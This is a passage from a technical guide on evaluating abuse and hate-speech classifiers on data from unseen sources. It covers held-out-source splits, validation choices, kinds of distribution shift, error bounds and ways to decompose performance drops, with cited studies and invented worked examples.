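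*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for detectors of rule violations. In that study, 68% of the test cases came from a rule that also supplied training cases. Removing them left the AUC at 0.96, so the overlap had not inflated the overall result. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.73 in one of the 19 domains, but only 31 test cases remained, too few to tell a real problem from chance.

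### Sources with only one class

Before comparing classes across sources, the developer has to map the labels to one scheme. Boulila and colleagues, for example, counted posts labelled "stress" as anxiety and posts labelled "bipolar" as depression. These choices alone can change the score on a new source.

A source is harder to handle when it has only one class, as with the hateful tweets that Arango and colleagues added from the Davidson dataset. Suppose a company adds 1,500 comments that researchers found by searching a social network for slurs, and all of them are abusive. On those comments, a classifier that recognises the network would give the same answers as one that recognises abuse. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's comparison, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The other six contain both, but two of those are more than 90% malicious.

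If every comment from the held-out source is abusive, the developer can measure recall but not false alarms, and AUC is undefined because there are no acceptable comments to rank below the abusive ones. A program that flags everything would get perfect recall. The best remedy is to collect acceptable comments from the same network. If that is impossible, the developer should report recall separately and leave this source out of the average.

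A related problem is that when a class occurs in only one source, holding out that source removes the class from training, so the classifier can't predict it correctly. Reddit collections that use the community as the label are an extreme case, because holding out the schizophrenia community may leave no schizophrenia posts to train on.

Lee and Benes (2026), in *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, worked out a remedy for laser scans of trees. Their benchmark combines 25 sources and 33 species, and 18 of the species occur in only one source. For each held-out group of sources G_k they scored only the species in

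S_k = {c : species c occurs in some source outside G_k}

For their main result they also required at least 50 training trees of that species from the same type of scanner and at least 20 test trees. The training minimum excludes cases like the field maple. Holding out one source with 1,228 field maples left only 2 from the same type of scanner in training, and accuracy fell from 83% to 0. That drop had more to do with the species being nearly missing from training than with the source being new.

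The remedy greatly narrows the test, since only 8 of the 33 species and 5,566 of the 17,707 trees met the conditions. Lee and Benes also left unscored species from the held-out sources in training, so those sources were not entirely new to the model. A strict held-out-source split would remove these examples from that fold's training data too.

### Assigning sources and retraining

A split is easy to balance when the data comes from thousands of small sources. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) describes a split of posts by user, with about 70% in training, 10% in validation and 20% in test, and the main label balanced in each part. Rarer attributes, such as the user's country, kept their natural proportions because balancing them would have meant discarding most of the posts.

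When a few sources are large, the split can't match exact proportions. Lee and Benes divided their 25 sources into five groups with similar numbers of trees. A simple way to do this is to go through the sources from largest to smallest, putting each in the group with the fewest examples so far. Developers should then check that every class they intend to score is still well represented in the training data.

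Each fold needs a new classifier trained from scratch, and anything else computed from the training data, such as a vocabulary or word frequencies, also needs to be recomputed. Lee and Benes calculated class frequencies from the training trees alone, but they scaled their images using three averages and three standard deviations from all 17,707 trees, including the held-out ones. This probably mattered little because only six numbers were involved.

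Holding out a large source also leaves less training data, which could lower the score by itself. Lee and Benes checked this in one fold by removing the same number of trees of each species and scanner type at random. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 45% when they removed the trees as whole sources, so the loss of data did not explain the drop.

### The validation set

Developers also use the validation set to decide when to stop training. Its texts can come from the training sources, a further held-out source, or the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these three options on image datasets in 2020 and found that the choice could change which training method looked best.

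Their table covers nine methods, two of which show the effect clearly. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to make a model ignore cues whose meaning differs between sources. One of the seven datasets was built to test this, using coloured images of handwritten digits in two classes. Colour predicts the class in each source, but the relation is reversed in one of the three sources. The figures are percent accuracy on unseen sources.

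| Labelled data for choosing settings | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training source held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test source | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

If the choice is based on the test source, IRM looks almost 12 points better than ordinary training on the coloured digits and slightly better overall. That advantage disappears if the choice is based on the training sources. The overall lead depends entirely on the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, ordinary training is nearly 2 points ahead even when the choice is based on the test source.

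Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain this by treating the choice of settings as itself a learning problem, which needs an assumption about how the test source relates to the training sources. Shortcuts raise scores on validation texts from the training sources, as with the two prolific forum members. Validating on a further held-out source can expose a shortcut, but it leaves less data for training. With three sources, one reserved for the test and another for validation, each trial classifier in the second row of the table could learn from only one. This may be why those results are so poor on the coloured digits.

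Across the seven datasets, validating on the training sources usually gave better results than holding out each source in turn, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude that it is the right method in general. Koh and colleagues preferred a separate set of validation sources, such as cameras that appear in neither training nor test. This is better when there are plenty of sources, because it imitates the real task and leaves the test source untouched. With only three or four sources, it may work better to keep the extra source in training and fix most settings in advance.

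Choosing settings on the test source gives a score that no developer could get for a truly new source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it only as a clearly labelled comparison, with one look at the test source for each of 20 settings and no early stopping. Lee and Benes say in their supplement that they used the held-out trees to choose which version of the model to keep from each training run. They followed the same rule for the random split, so the comparison between the two splits is reasonably fair. But they also recommend their 60% accuracy on held-out sources as a forecast for a new forest, and it is probably too high for that.

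Using one validation set for many decisions can also make a classifier look better than it is. Boulila and colleagues divided their validation set into five parts and used different parts to adjust the models' confidence, select a combination of models and adjust the combined confidence. Macro-F1 averaged 0.842 this way and was 0.844 when they selected the models on the full validation set, so reuse had little effect in that case.

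### One fixed test source or each source in turn

Suppose a developer has six sources and wants to compare 20 settings. With one fixed test source and one fixed validation source, this takes 20 training runs. Leave-one-source-out with one validation source per fold takes 6 × 20 = 120. Using each of the five remaining sources in turn for validation, then retraining with the best settings, takes 6 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 606. For a small classifier these runs may take minutes, but Lee and Benes needed about six hours per fold on one graphics card, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their comparison.

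The extra runs show how much the result depends on the choice of test source. In Lee and Benes's five folds, the drop in accuracy ranged from 20 to 61 points, so a team with a single fixed test group could have reported either figure.

A fixed test source is more useful for comparing systems over several years, because every team tests on the same texts. It also makes sense when one source closely resembles the intended use. If a firm plans to sell its filter to news sites but has comments from only one such site, the filter's result on that site is more relevant than an average that includes gaming and parenting sites.

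### Six sources from start to finish

The company with the gaming, football and parenting forums now wants to sell its filter to other forums, so it splits the data by platform. It adds comments from a video site and a news site, as well as the 1,500 abusive comments from the slur search. The video site's labels are "toxic", "very toxic" and "fine", and the company maps the first two to "abusive". The news site also labels spam, which no other source does. All the numbers are invented.

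The checks show two links between sources. Members who post in both the gaming and football forums wrote 400 of the gaming comments and 300 of the football comments, and the video and news sites have 100 comments in common. The company uses the parenting forum for validation because it is the smallest source with both abusive and acceptable comments. When the parenting forum is the test source, the company uses the football forum for validation instead.

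| Test source | Abusive / acceptable / spam | Validation source | Training comments before deletion | Deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 500 / 4,500 / 0 | Parenting | 11,500 | 300 | Macro-F1 and AUC |
| Football | 300 / 2,700 / 0 | Parenting | 13,500 | 400 | Macro-F1 and AUC |
| Parenting | 200 / 1,800 / 0 | Football | 13,500 | 400 | Macro-F1 and AUC |
| Video site | 1,000 / 3,000 / 0 | Parenting | 12,500 | 100 | Macro-F1 and AUC |
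| News site | 300 / 2,300 / 400 | Parenting | 13,500 | 100 | Macro-F1 and AUC, without spam |
| Slur search | 1,500 / 0 / 0 | Parenting | 15,000 | 0 | Recall only |

When gaming is the test source, the company deletes the 300 football comments by gaming members from training. When parenting is the test source, football is the validation source, so the company deletes the 400 gaming comments by football members from training. When the news site is the test source, no spam is left in training, so the company scores only the site's 2,600 non-spam comments.

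The company averages the first five results and reports recall on the slur search separately. It also repeats the first five folds without the slur-search comments in training. If the scores rise, the classifier learned more from those comments about their source than about abuse, and the company should leave them out of the product's training data.

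## What changes from one source to the next

When a filter does worse on the held-out gaming forum than on its training forums, the cause may lie in the comments, in how many of them are abusive, or in what the gaming moderators count as abuse. Each of these calls for a different remedy. To define them, let P_A(x, y) and P_B(x, y) be the distributions of texts x and labels y in a training source A and a new source B. Either distribution factors in two ways:

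P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

- **Covariate shift:** P_A(x) ≠ P_B(x), while P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x). Gaming members invent a new insult. Moderators on every forum would remove it, but the classifier has never met the word.
- **Base-rate shift:** P_A(y) ≠ P_B(y), while P_A(x | y) = P_B(x | y). Abusive comments on the cookery forum look like those elsewhere, but they make up 1% of comments instead of 10%.
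- **Labelling shift:** P_A(y | x) ≠ P_B(y | x). The parenting forum removes "you're trash, quit", and the gaming forum lets it stand.

Base-rate shift and labelling shift overlap when a text is ambiguous. A change in the base rate then also changes P(y | x), because the odds that the text is abusive rise and fall with the overall odds of abuse. A comment with a 50% chance of being abusive on a forum where 35% of comments are abusive has only a 2% chance on a forum where 1% are, even if the moderators apply the same rules. The term "labelling shift" is best kept for differences that remain after accounting for the base rate.

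### Rarer abuse

As the opening forum example showed, the same classifier is less precise where abuse is rarer. With recall r, false positive rate f and a share π of abusive posts,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table shows this for a filter that catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, run on 10,000 posts from each of two sources.

| | 35% abusive | 1% abusive |
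|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 3,500 | 100 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 2,800 | 80 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 325 | 495 |
| Precision | 90% | 14% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

In the second column, six of every seven flags are wrong. To get back to 90% precision there, the filter would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to 0.09%.

Gaps this large are normal between research data and real platforms. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) gives the class shares of six widely used English datasets, and abuse is far more common in all six than in that estimate.

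| Dataset | Platform | Share in any abusive class |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Twitter | 83% |
| TRAC | Facebook | 58% |
| AMI Evalita (misogyny) | Twitter | 45% |
| SemEval 2019 | Twitter | 42% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 32% |
| Toxic comments | Wikipedia | 10% |

Much of the difference between sources comes from how the text was collected. Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 selected for having strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. About 4% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of the selected ones.

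Searching for offensive words also changes which abuse ends up in the data. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) counted hateful tweets with and without a known hate word. In the data of Founta and colleagues, who combined random sampling with a word search, there were only about 10 hateful tweets without such a word for every 100 with one. The same paper also describes a dataset built without hate-word filtering, in which 14% of tweets were hateful. So a pure base-rate shift, with P(x | y) unchanged, is rare in practice.

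The share of hateful posts and the content of the other posts can both change from one source to the next. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took a random sample of 240,000 tweets from everything posted on Twitter on one day in September 2022, divided equally among eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Public hate-speech detectors had a mean average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on existing research datasets. A random ranking scores about the base rate, so some of this fall would have happened even if the detectors had separated hateful tweets from the rest equally well. But the non-hateful tweets had changed too. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 to 1 (French) and 19 to 1 (Portuguese), and made up about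 a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

### Different definitions of abuse

Labels with similar names can cover quite different texts, as the annotation guidelines of four datasets show.

| Dataset and label | What the label covers |
|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, hate speech | Slurs and attacks on minorities, but also unfounded criticism of a minority and support for hashtags such as #BanIslam |
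| Davidson, hate speech | Language that expresses hatred of a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members; offensive words alone are not enough |
| Founta, abusive | Strongly impolite language with profanity that demeans someone or shows intense emotion |
| Wikipedia, toxic | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave a discussion |

Read literally, these definitions put swearing at a referee in the Founta class but not in Davidson's hate speech class, and a polite argument for #BanIslam in Waseem and Hovy's class but probably not in Founta's. The definitions also differ on politics. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hateful, and political groups were the target of 66% of the hate in their German sample. The hate-speech definition that Founta and colleagues gave their annotators lists race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation,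 disability and gender, but not politics. A classifier that had learned this definition perfectly could miss most of what Tonneau and colleagues count as hate in German.

Even annotators with the same guidelines have trouble with these categories. Founta and colleagues began with five kinds of abuse and asked 10 to 20 people to label each of 88 tweets. These annotators mostly disagreed on the kind of abuse. The team then merged "offensive" and "aggressive" into "abusive" and dropped "cyberbullying". After these changes, at least four of five annotators agreed on almost 70% of tweets in a sample of 300. The final categories therefore depend partly on which distinctions the annotators could make.

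Fortuna and colleagues compared categories across their six datasets by averaging the word vectors of all the messages in each category. The hate speech category in Davidson's dataset was close to SemEval's but further from Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to Wikipedia's "toxic" than to AMI Evalita's "misogynous", even though "sexism" and "misogynous" should mean nearly the same thing. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most of the public datasets are incompatible. But the averages reflect subject matter as well as definitions, so two teams with identical guidelines would also get distant categories if one collected tweets about football and the other collected tweets about immigration.

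In their other experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran one fixed classifier, the toxicity model of Google's Perspective service, on every category. Its F1 for toxicity was higher on the Davidson data than on the Wikipedia data, and its F1 for "aggression" in TRAC was lower than both. They attribute such differences to definitions, sampling and inconsistent annotation. Base rates alone could produce a large gap between the Davidson and Wikipedia scores, since a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.91 on the first and 0.18 on the second. The inconsistent annotation is easier to confirm. In the Wikipedia data, 317 comments are labelled "obscene" but not "toxic", although obscenity is supposed to be a subtype of toxicity.

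### Topic or definition

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, tried to separate the effects of topic and definition. They use "task-formulation bias" for differences in class definitions and annotation, which correspond to labelling shift, and "selection bias" for differences in topics and class sizes, which combine covariate and base-rate shift. They trained BERT on 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or normal, and tested it on tweets from two other datasets. The last column gives the results after they removed normal comments on Wikipedia-specific topics, such as page editing and copyright, from the training data.

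| Test tweets | Share classified correctly | After removing Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racist | 35% | 40% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% |

The overall macro-F1 was about 0.90 despite the failures on racism and sexism, because almost three quarters of the abusive test tweets belonged to the easiest class. That class also has the definition closest to Wikipedia's.

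The effect of topics is well supported. Wikipedia-specific subjects accounted for 58% of the normal training comments but only 21% of the normal tweets. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained only on those subjects, the classifier flagged far more of the normal tweets, apparently because it classified anything unlike a discussion of page editing as toxic. Removing the normal comments on these subjects raised accuracy in every class. Changing the class ratio did not, because adding normal comments to the training data reduced false alarms but increased missed abuse. Macro-F1 was 0.90 both with equal classes and with ten normal comments per toxic one.

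It is less clear how much differing definitions matter. Removing topics gained at most 5 points, so most of the 68-point gap between the abusive and sexist tweets remains unexplained. Differing definitions may account for the rest, but so may the content of the tweets. Less than half of the abuse in the Waseem and Hovy data is explicit, and Wikipedia editors seldom discuss subjects such as women commentating on football. Among tweets on the most openly obscene topic, the classifier recognised almost all of those in the four abusive classes but classified only 26% of the normal ones correctly. To find out whether the definitions differ in practice, someone would have to ask annotators whether the missed tweets are toxic under Wikipedia's rule.

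### Telling the shifts apart

Relabelling is the most direct test for labelling shift. The developer takes a random sample from the new source, hides the original labels, and has annotators label the sample under the training source's rules. Suppose a filter trained on the parenting forum has an error rate of 8% there and 24% on the gaming forum. If its error on the gaming comments falls to 14% after relabelling, the gaming forum's different rules account for about 10 of the 16 extra percentage points. The annotators should also relabel some parenting comments, because they will sometimes disagree with the original moderators even under the same rules.

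To correct for base-rate shift, the developer can reweight the test data from source B to match source A's share of abuse. If π_A and π_B are the shares of abusive texts in the two sources, each abusive text from B gets the weight π_A / π_B, and each acceptable one gets (1 − π_A) / (1 − π_B). With two classes and a fixed threshold, this is equivalent to measuring recall and the false positive rate on B, then calculating precision with A's base rate. If the score returns to its old level, the classifier separates the classes as well as before. The method needs enough texts of both classes, because reweighting can't make a recall estimate from ten abusive comments reliable.

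To detect a change in the texts, one can train a second classifier to predict which source a text came from. If it is wrong on a share ε of unseen texts, with equal numbers from each source, the proxy A-distance is

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The measure is 0 when the second classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. It comes from a 2006 paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. They trained a program on the *Wall Street Journal* to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then applied it to biomedical abstracts. They represented the words in three ways: the original three million features, a random compression of these to 200 numbers, and a compression learned from how words are used in both sources.

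| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Error in naming the source | Tagging error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.80 | 5% | 25% |
| Random compression | 0.22 | 44% | 56% |
| Learned compression | 0.21 | 45% | 22% |

The two compressions made the source almost equally hard to identify, but the random one also discarded information the program needed for tagging. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee a low error, and a large distance doesn't guarantee a high one, as Larson and Shah's nearly perfectly separable film reviews showed.

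Source prediction cannot detect labelling shift, because the source predictor is not given the labels. It is also affected by base-rate shift, because a source with more abuse contains more abusive words. Training the source predictor separately on abusive and acceptable texts removes this effect, provided that both sources apply the same labelling rule.

### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David and colleagues also used the distance to bound the error on a new source. In the form that later work uses, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) restate in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, the bound is

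R_B(f) ≤ R̂_A(f) + ½ d(A, B) + λ + s

It holds with a chosen high probability for every classifier f in the set H from which the learning algorithm selects.

- R_B(f) is the error of f on the new source.
- R̂_A(f) is its error on the labelled sample from the training source.
- d(A, B) measures the difference between the texts. For any two classifiers in H, compare how often they disagree on A and on B; d is twice the largest difference. The proxy A-distance is a practical stand-in for it.
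- λ is the lowest total error, on A plus B, that any single classifier in H can achieve.
- s allows for the limited sample. It shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the complexity of H.

To prove the bound, let h be the classifier that achieves λ. On B, f can be wrong only where h is wrong or where f and h disagree. Their rate of disagreement on B exceeds their rate on A by at most ½ d, and on A they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

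The upper bound can be far too high to predict the actual error. In the tagging example with the original features, half the proxy distance alone was 0.90, while the actual error was 0.25. Ben-David and colleagues also warn that their approximation of the distance does not give a valid bound.

The larger problem is λ, the combined error on both sources of the best single classifier, which nobody can calculate without labels from the new source. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that both sources follow the same labelling rule and that λ is small. If the gaming forum permits half of what the parenting forum removes, no classifier given only the text can match both forums' decisions, so λ is large however similar the comments are.

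Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which the measurable terms are small but the error is as large as possible. Source A consists of numbers between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Source B consists of numbers between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right on both, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every number in A and subtracting 1 from every number in B makes both sources cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. The distance between them is then 0, but every number has opposite labels in the two sources. A classifier with no errors on A is now wrong on all of B, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

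Differing base rates cause a similar problem. If 35% of A and 1% of B is abusive, and a representation makes the two sources look identical, any classifier using it must flag the same share of both. Its error rates on A and B then add up to at least 34%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes more generally that, when base rates differ, aligning the features more closely increases the joint error.

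### Dividing a drop between texts and labels

With some labelled texts from the new source, a developer can estimate how much of the extra error comes from each kind of change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the sources on the kinds of text that both contain. They define a shared distribution S that is large where both sources have many texts:

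S(x) ∝ P_A(x) P_B(x) / (P_A(x) + P_B(x))

Nobody can sample from S directly, so they reweight the real texts. With equal numbers from each source, the steps are as follows.

1. Train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that text x came from B.
2. Weight each text from A by π(x) and each text from B by 1 − π(x), so that texts typical of only one source count for little.
3. Calculate the weighted average error on A's texts, E_A, and on B's texts, E_B.
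4. Split the increase in error into three parts:

R_B − R_A = (E_A − R_A) + (E_B − E_A) + (R_B − E_B)

E_A − R_A is the effect of difficult but familiar texts becoming more common. E_B − E_A is the effect of switching from A's labels to B's on the same mix of texts. R_B − E_B is the effect of texts that are rare or absent in A.

Suppose a classifier trained on the football forum moves to the gaming forum, with these invented figures.

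| Kind of comment | Share, football | Share, gaming | Share in S | Error, football | Error, gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Joking threats | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Gaming slang | 0% | 30% | 0% | none to measure | 40% |

The error rises from 9% on the football forum to 27.5% on the gaming forum. Of the 18.5 extra points, 1 comes from the changed mix of familiar comments, which raises the error to 10%. Another 10 come from the gaming forum's different labels for those comments, which raise it to 20%, and the remaining 7.5 come from gaming slang. Labelling more gaming slang would address the errors from slang, but the forums have different rules for joking threats, so someone has to decide which rule the product should follow.

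Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, where they knew what had changed. A model that predicted employment without data on education was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between people's recorded features and employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The model did worse on the general population, and the method correctly attributed this to people unlike those in the training data.

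The Maryland result shows that the label term can be large even when the rules don't change, and the same can happen with text. "I'm going to destroy you" may be a joke on one forum and a threat on another, and moderators who read the whole thread would label the two differently under the same rule. A classifier that sees one comment at a time lacks that context, just as the employment model had no data on education. Researchers can distinguish missing context from different rules by relabelling the comments with the whole thread in view.

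The method also needs the sources to overlap. If the source predictor is almost always right, which can easily happen with text, nearly all the weights are close to zero and the estimates depend on a few unusual comments. Cai and colleagues allow coarser features, such as topics, in place of the full text, but any differences within a topic then count towards the label term. Using the label as the feature turns the method into a measure of base-rate shift.

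### A drop that mixes all three shifts

Changes of dataset and language need separate tests because they can lower scores by different amounts. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a set of about 13,000 English tweets labelled offensive or not, and tested it on MLMA, a hate-speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. They call this fall of 0.364 the dataset effect, since the language is the same, and attribute it mainly to different annotation standards. Macro-F1 was lower still in French (0.366) and Arabic (0.254), which gives language effects of 0.065 and 0.177 relative to the English part.

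The difference in base rates could explain about half of the 0.364 drop in macro-F1. Roughly a third of OLID is offensive, compared with 88.2% of the English MLMA test set. The model caught 67.9% of the offensive tweets in OLID, and its macro-F1 of 0.795 there implies a false positive rate of about 10%. If those two rates stayed the same but 88.2% of tweets were offensive, macro-F1 would fall by 0.18, to 0.61.

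The other 0.18 must come from changes in the error rates. If the false positive rate stayed at 10%, recall would have to fall to about 41%. Differences in annotation standards may well contribute, and so does the way Ren and colleagues converted the labels. MLMA annotators could mark a tweet as normal, offensive, abusive, hateful, disrespectful or fearful, in any combination. The conversion counts a tweet as offensive unless they marked it only "normal", so a tweet marked only "fearful" counts as a miss if the model doesn't flag it. The conversion also raises the base rate, so a stricter one would change both parts of the drop. The texts differ too, because the MLMA team found its tweets by searching for words about group identity.

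The same calculation makes the language effects larger. French and Arabic have more balanced classes than English, with 79.6% and 72.7% offensive tweets, so unchanged error rates would give them higher macro-F1 scores than English, at 0.68 and 0.72, but their actual scores are lower. The shortfall from the expected score is 0.18 in English, 0.32 in French and 0.47 in Arabic, so the language effects are about 0.14 and 0.29 instead of 0.065 and 0.177. These figures are rough because macro-F1 cannot be split exactly into additive parts. They still count against Ren and colleagues' conclusion that class balance matters more than the distance between languages, since Arabic has the largest drop despite having the most balanced classes of the three.

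## Measuring the drop and its uncertainty

A filter that scores 90 on its training forums and 75 on a new one may not have learned something particular to the new forum, or the new forum's comments may be harder to classify. For example, if members of a gaming forum are so ironic that even experienced moderators often disagree about their comments, a classifier trained on that forum will also make many mistakes there. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to compare the 75 with the score of a classifier trained on the new forum.

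### Observed drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, compare three scores. Let S_AA be the score of a model trained and tested on source A, S_AB the score of the same model on source B, and S_BB the score of a model trained and tested on B. Then

observed drop = S_AA − S_AB

target drop = S_BB − S_AB

They call the observed drop the "source drop". Subtracting one line from the other gives

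observed drop − target drop = S_AA − S_BB

The two drops therefore differ by the gap between the two in-distribution scores. That gap does not depend on how well a model transfers from A to B. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on source A and 75 on both B and C.

| Test source | Model trained on A | Model trained on the test source | Observed drop | Target drop |
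|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |

The observed drop is 15 points in both rows. On B, 10 of those points come from B being harder, and only 5 from the model not having been trained on it. On C, the model trained on A scores higher than a model trained on C itself. This can happen by chance, or because a source's data is less useful for training. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elementary mathematics, which may solve the easy problems in a graduate-level set better than a model trained only on graduate-level problems.

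The observed drop measures how far off the old score was as a forecast. The target drop is more useful for deciding whether to label comments from the new forum, because it estimates how much training on them could help. An operator who only wants to know whether the filter is good enough for the new forum needs only S_AB.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for more than 14,000 moves between sources, across 21 models and seven language tasks. Most of the sources were topics or product categories. For models trained on a single source, the gap in difficulty explained 27% to 96% of the variation in the observed drop and 2% to 60% of the variation in the target drop, depending on the task. Some of its link with the observed drop is arithmetic, because the observed drop includes the gap in difficulty by definition. These percentages measure variation in the drops, so the target drop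 could still be large on every move.

A model's score on a new source usually correlated more strongly with the difficulty of that source than with the model's score on its training source. In natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the correlation was 0.82 with S_BB, which reflects the new source's difficulty, and −0.28 with S_AA, the score on the training source. A model's score on its training source is therefore a poor predictor of its score on a particular new source, and even a small labelled sample from the new source may help more.

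The two drops have the same average if every source takes its turn as training and test source, because S_AA and S_BB then cover the same set of scores. The averages differ when researchers test only on hard sources. In the example from Calderon and colleagues, both drops average 2.5 across all six moves between A, B and C. Across the three moves to a harder source, the observed drop averages 15 and the target drop 1.7. They conclude that studies using deliberately difficult test sets tend to exaggerate how badly models generalise.

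But some large drops were real. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, which identifies opinions about particular features of a product, the best trained model's worst observed drop was 35.3 points and its worst target drop was 32.4. For GPT-4, a 2023 model that saw only four examples from another source in its prompt, the figures were 28.9 and 6.9. Since no target drop exceeded 6.9, at least 22 of the 28.9 points came from a harder test source.

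The target drop has its own weakness, because S_BB usually comes from a random split of source B. If two members wrote most of the abuse on the new forum, a model trained there can score well by recognising them, which makes the target drop look too large. Holding out authors within B avoids this.

### Baselines in WILDS

Koh and colleagues faced the same choice of baseline for the ten datasets in their benchmark. In every comparison below, the score on new sources is the same and only the in-distribution baseline changes.

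| Comparison | Baseline model trained on | Baseline model tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Training sources | Other texts from the training sources | Includes any difference in difficulty |
| Test-to-test | New sources | New sources | Needs a large labelled training set from the new sources |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and new sources | New sources | One model has to fit both, so the baseline may be too low |

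The train-to-train comparison gives the observed drop, and the test-to-test comparison gives the target drop. Koh and colleagues had too little data from the new sources to use test-to-test for their ten main datasets. They preferred mixed-to-test where they could use it, and accepted train-to-train where they had many interchangeable sources. For example, if thousands of code repositories are split at random between training and test, the test repositories should be about as hard as the training ones.

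The choice of baseline can change the measured drop. In one dataset of microscope images of cells, where the sources are laboratory batches, accuracy was 35.9% on the training batches and 29.9% on new batches, a drop of 6.0 points. When Koh and colleagues replaced some training images with images from the test batches, accuracy on those batches rose to 39.8%, which makes the drop 9.9 points. The first comparison understated the drop mainly because the test images from the training batches included more of a rare cell type that the model classified poorly.

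Their tests on Amazon reviews show the same problem with text. They trained BERT to predict star ratings from reviews in four product categories, then tested it on other categories. It was right for 75.4% of reviews in the categories it was trained on and 91.2% of gift card reviews, a difference of almost 16 points. For two categories, they also report the accuracy of a model trained on that category.

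| New category | Not in training | Trained on this category | Observed drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, shoes and jewellery | 75.2% | 83.0% | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Pet supplies | 76.8% | 78.8% | −1.4 | 2.0 |

Training on clothing reviews would have raised accuracy on clothing by about 8 points, but a developer who looked only at the observed drop would think the model had no trouble with that category. The pet supplies figures are less certain, because with roughly 1,000 test reviews per category, each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. Some of the category-specific models also had much less training data, which makes their target drops too small.

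### Keeping the test texts fixed

The cleanest design uses one set of test texts and changes only whether their source was in training.

1. Set aside a test sample from the new source, and delete its authors and near-copies from all other data.
2. Train a classifier on N texts from the other sources.
3. Replace some of the N texts with the same number of further texts from the new source, and train a second classifier with the same settings.
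4. Score both classifiers on the test sample and compare them text by text.

The difficulty of the texts, the share of abuse and the moderators' labels are now the same for both scores. The difference between the scores measures everything the second classifier learned from the new source, including its slang and local rules. Recognising the test authors can't add to this difference, because step 1 removes them.

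In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels 91% of comments from its training forums but only 76% of 1,000 gaming comments, a drop of 15 points. A second classifier, trained with other gaming comments in place of football ones, correctly labels 86% of the same 1,000. Leaving gaming out of training therefore accounts for 10 points of the drop. The other 5 remain even with gaming in training, so they probably reflect harder comments.

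Using the same test texts also makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual test items, since two models usually get many of the same items wrong. If the second classifier corrects 130 of the first one's mistakes and makes 30 new ones, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 1.7. Both standard errors apply only to this gaming forum, and the difference between the classifiers could be very different on another forum.

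### Mean, worst-source and pooled scores

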